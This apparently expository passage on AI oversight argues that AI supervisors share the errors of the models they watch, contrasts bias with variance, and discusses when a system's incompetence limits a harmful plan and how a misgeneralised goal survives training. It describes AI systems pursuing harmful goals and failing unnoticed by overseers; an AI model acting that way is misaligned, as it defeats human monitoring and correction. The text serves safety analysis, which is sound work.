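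Developers increasingly use AI models to supervise other models, and Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models grow. A supervisor can then miss the same problems as the system it watches, as an identical copy could. How much this matters depends on whether the errors are mostly bias or variance. Averaging several answers from the same model reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. If bias² is 1 and variance is 9, averaging nine independent answers cuts the total error from 10 to 2, half of which is bias. Asking more copies can therefore prevent many accidents, provided the answers can be compared before anyone acts on them, but it does little about a bad goal that all the copies share.

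### When each effect is stronger

Incompetence protects people most when a harmful plan requires many unfamiliar steps, failed attempts are easy to see, and someone is able and willing to shut the system down. It protects them much less when the plan consists mainly of tasks the system has practised, or when the system can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

A bad goal is more likely to survive training if developers rarely create situations where the intended goal and an easier substitute call for different actions. It is more dangerous if the system then works for long periods without correction. Varied training and continued supervision reduce both problems, though neither helps much with situations that nobody thought to test.

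Making a system more reliable in unfamiliar situations reduces the risk if it has the intended goal, but if its goal is harmful, the same improvement can turn an attempt that would almost certainly have failed into one that may succeed. Developers therefore have a reason to look for bad goals while the system still makes mistakes that could reveal them, and to check again after each large gain in reliability.
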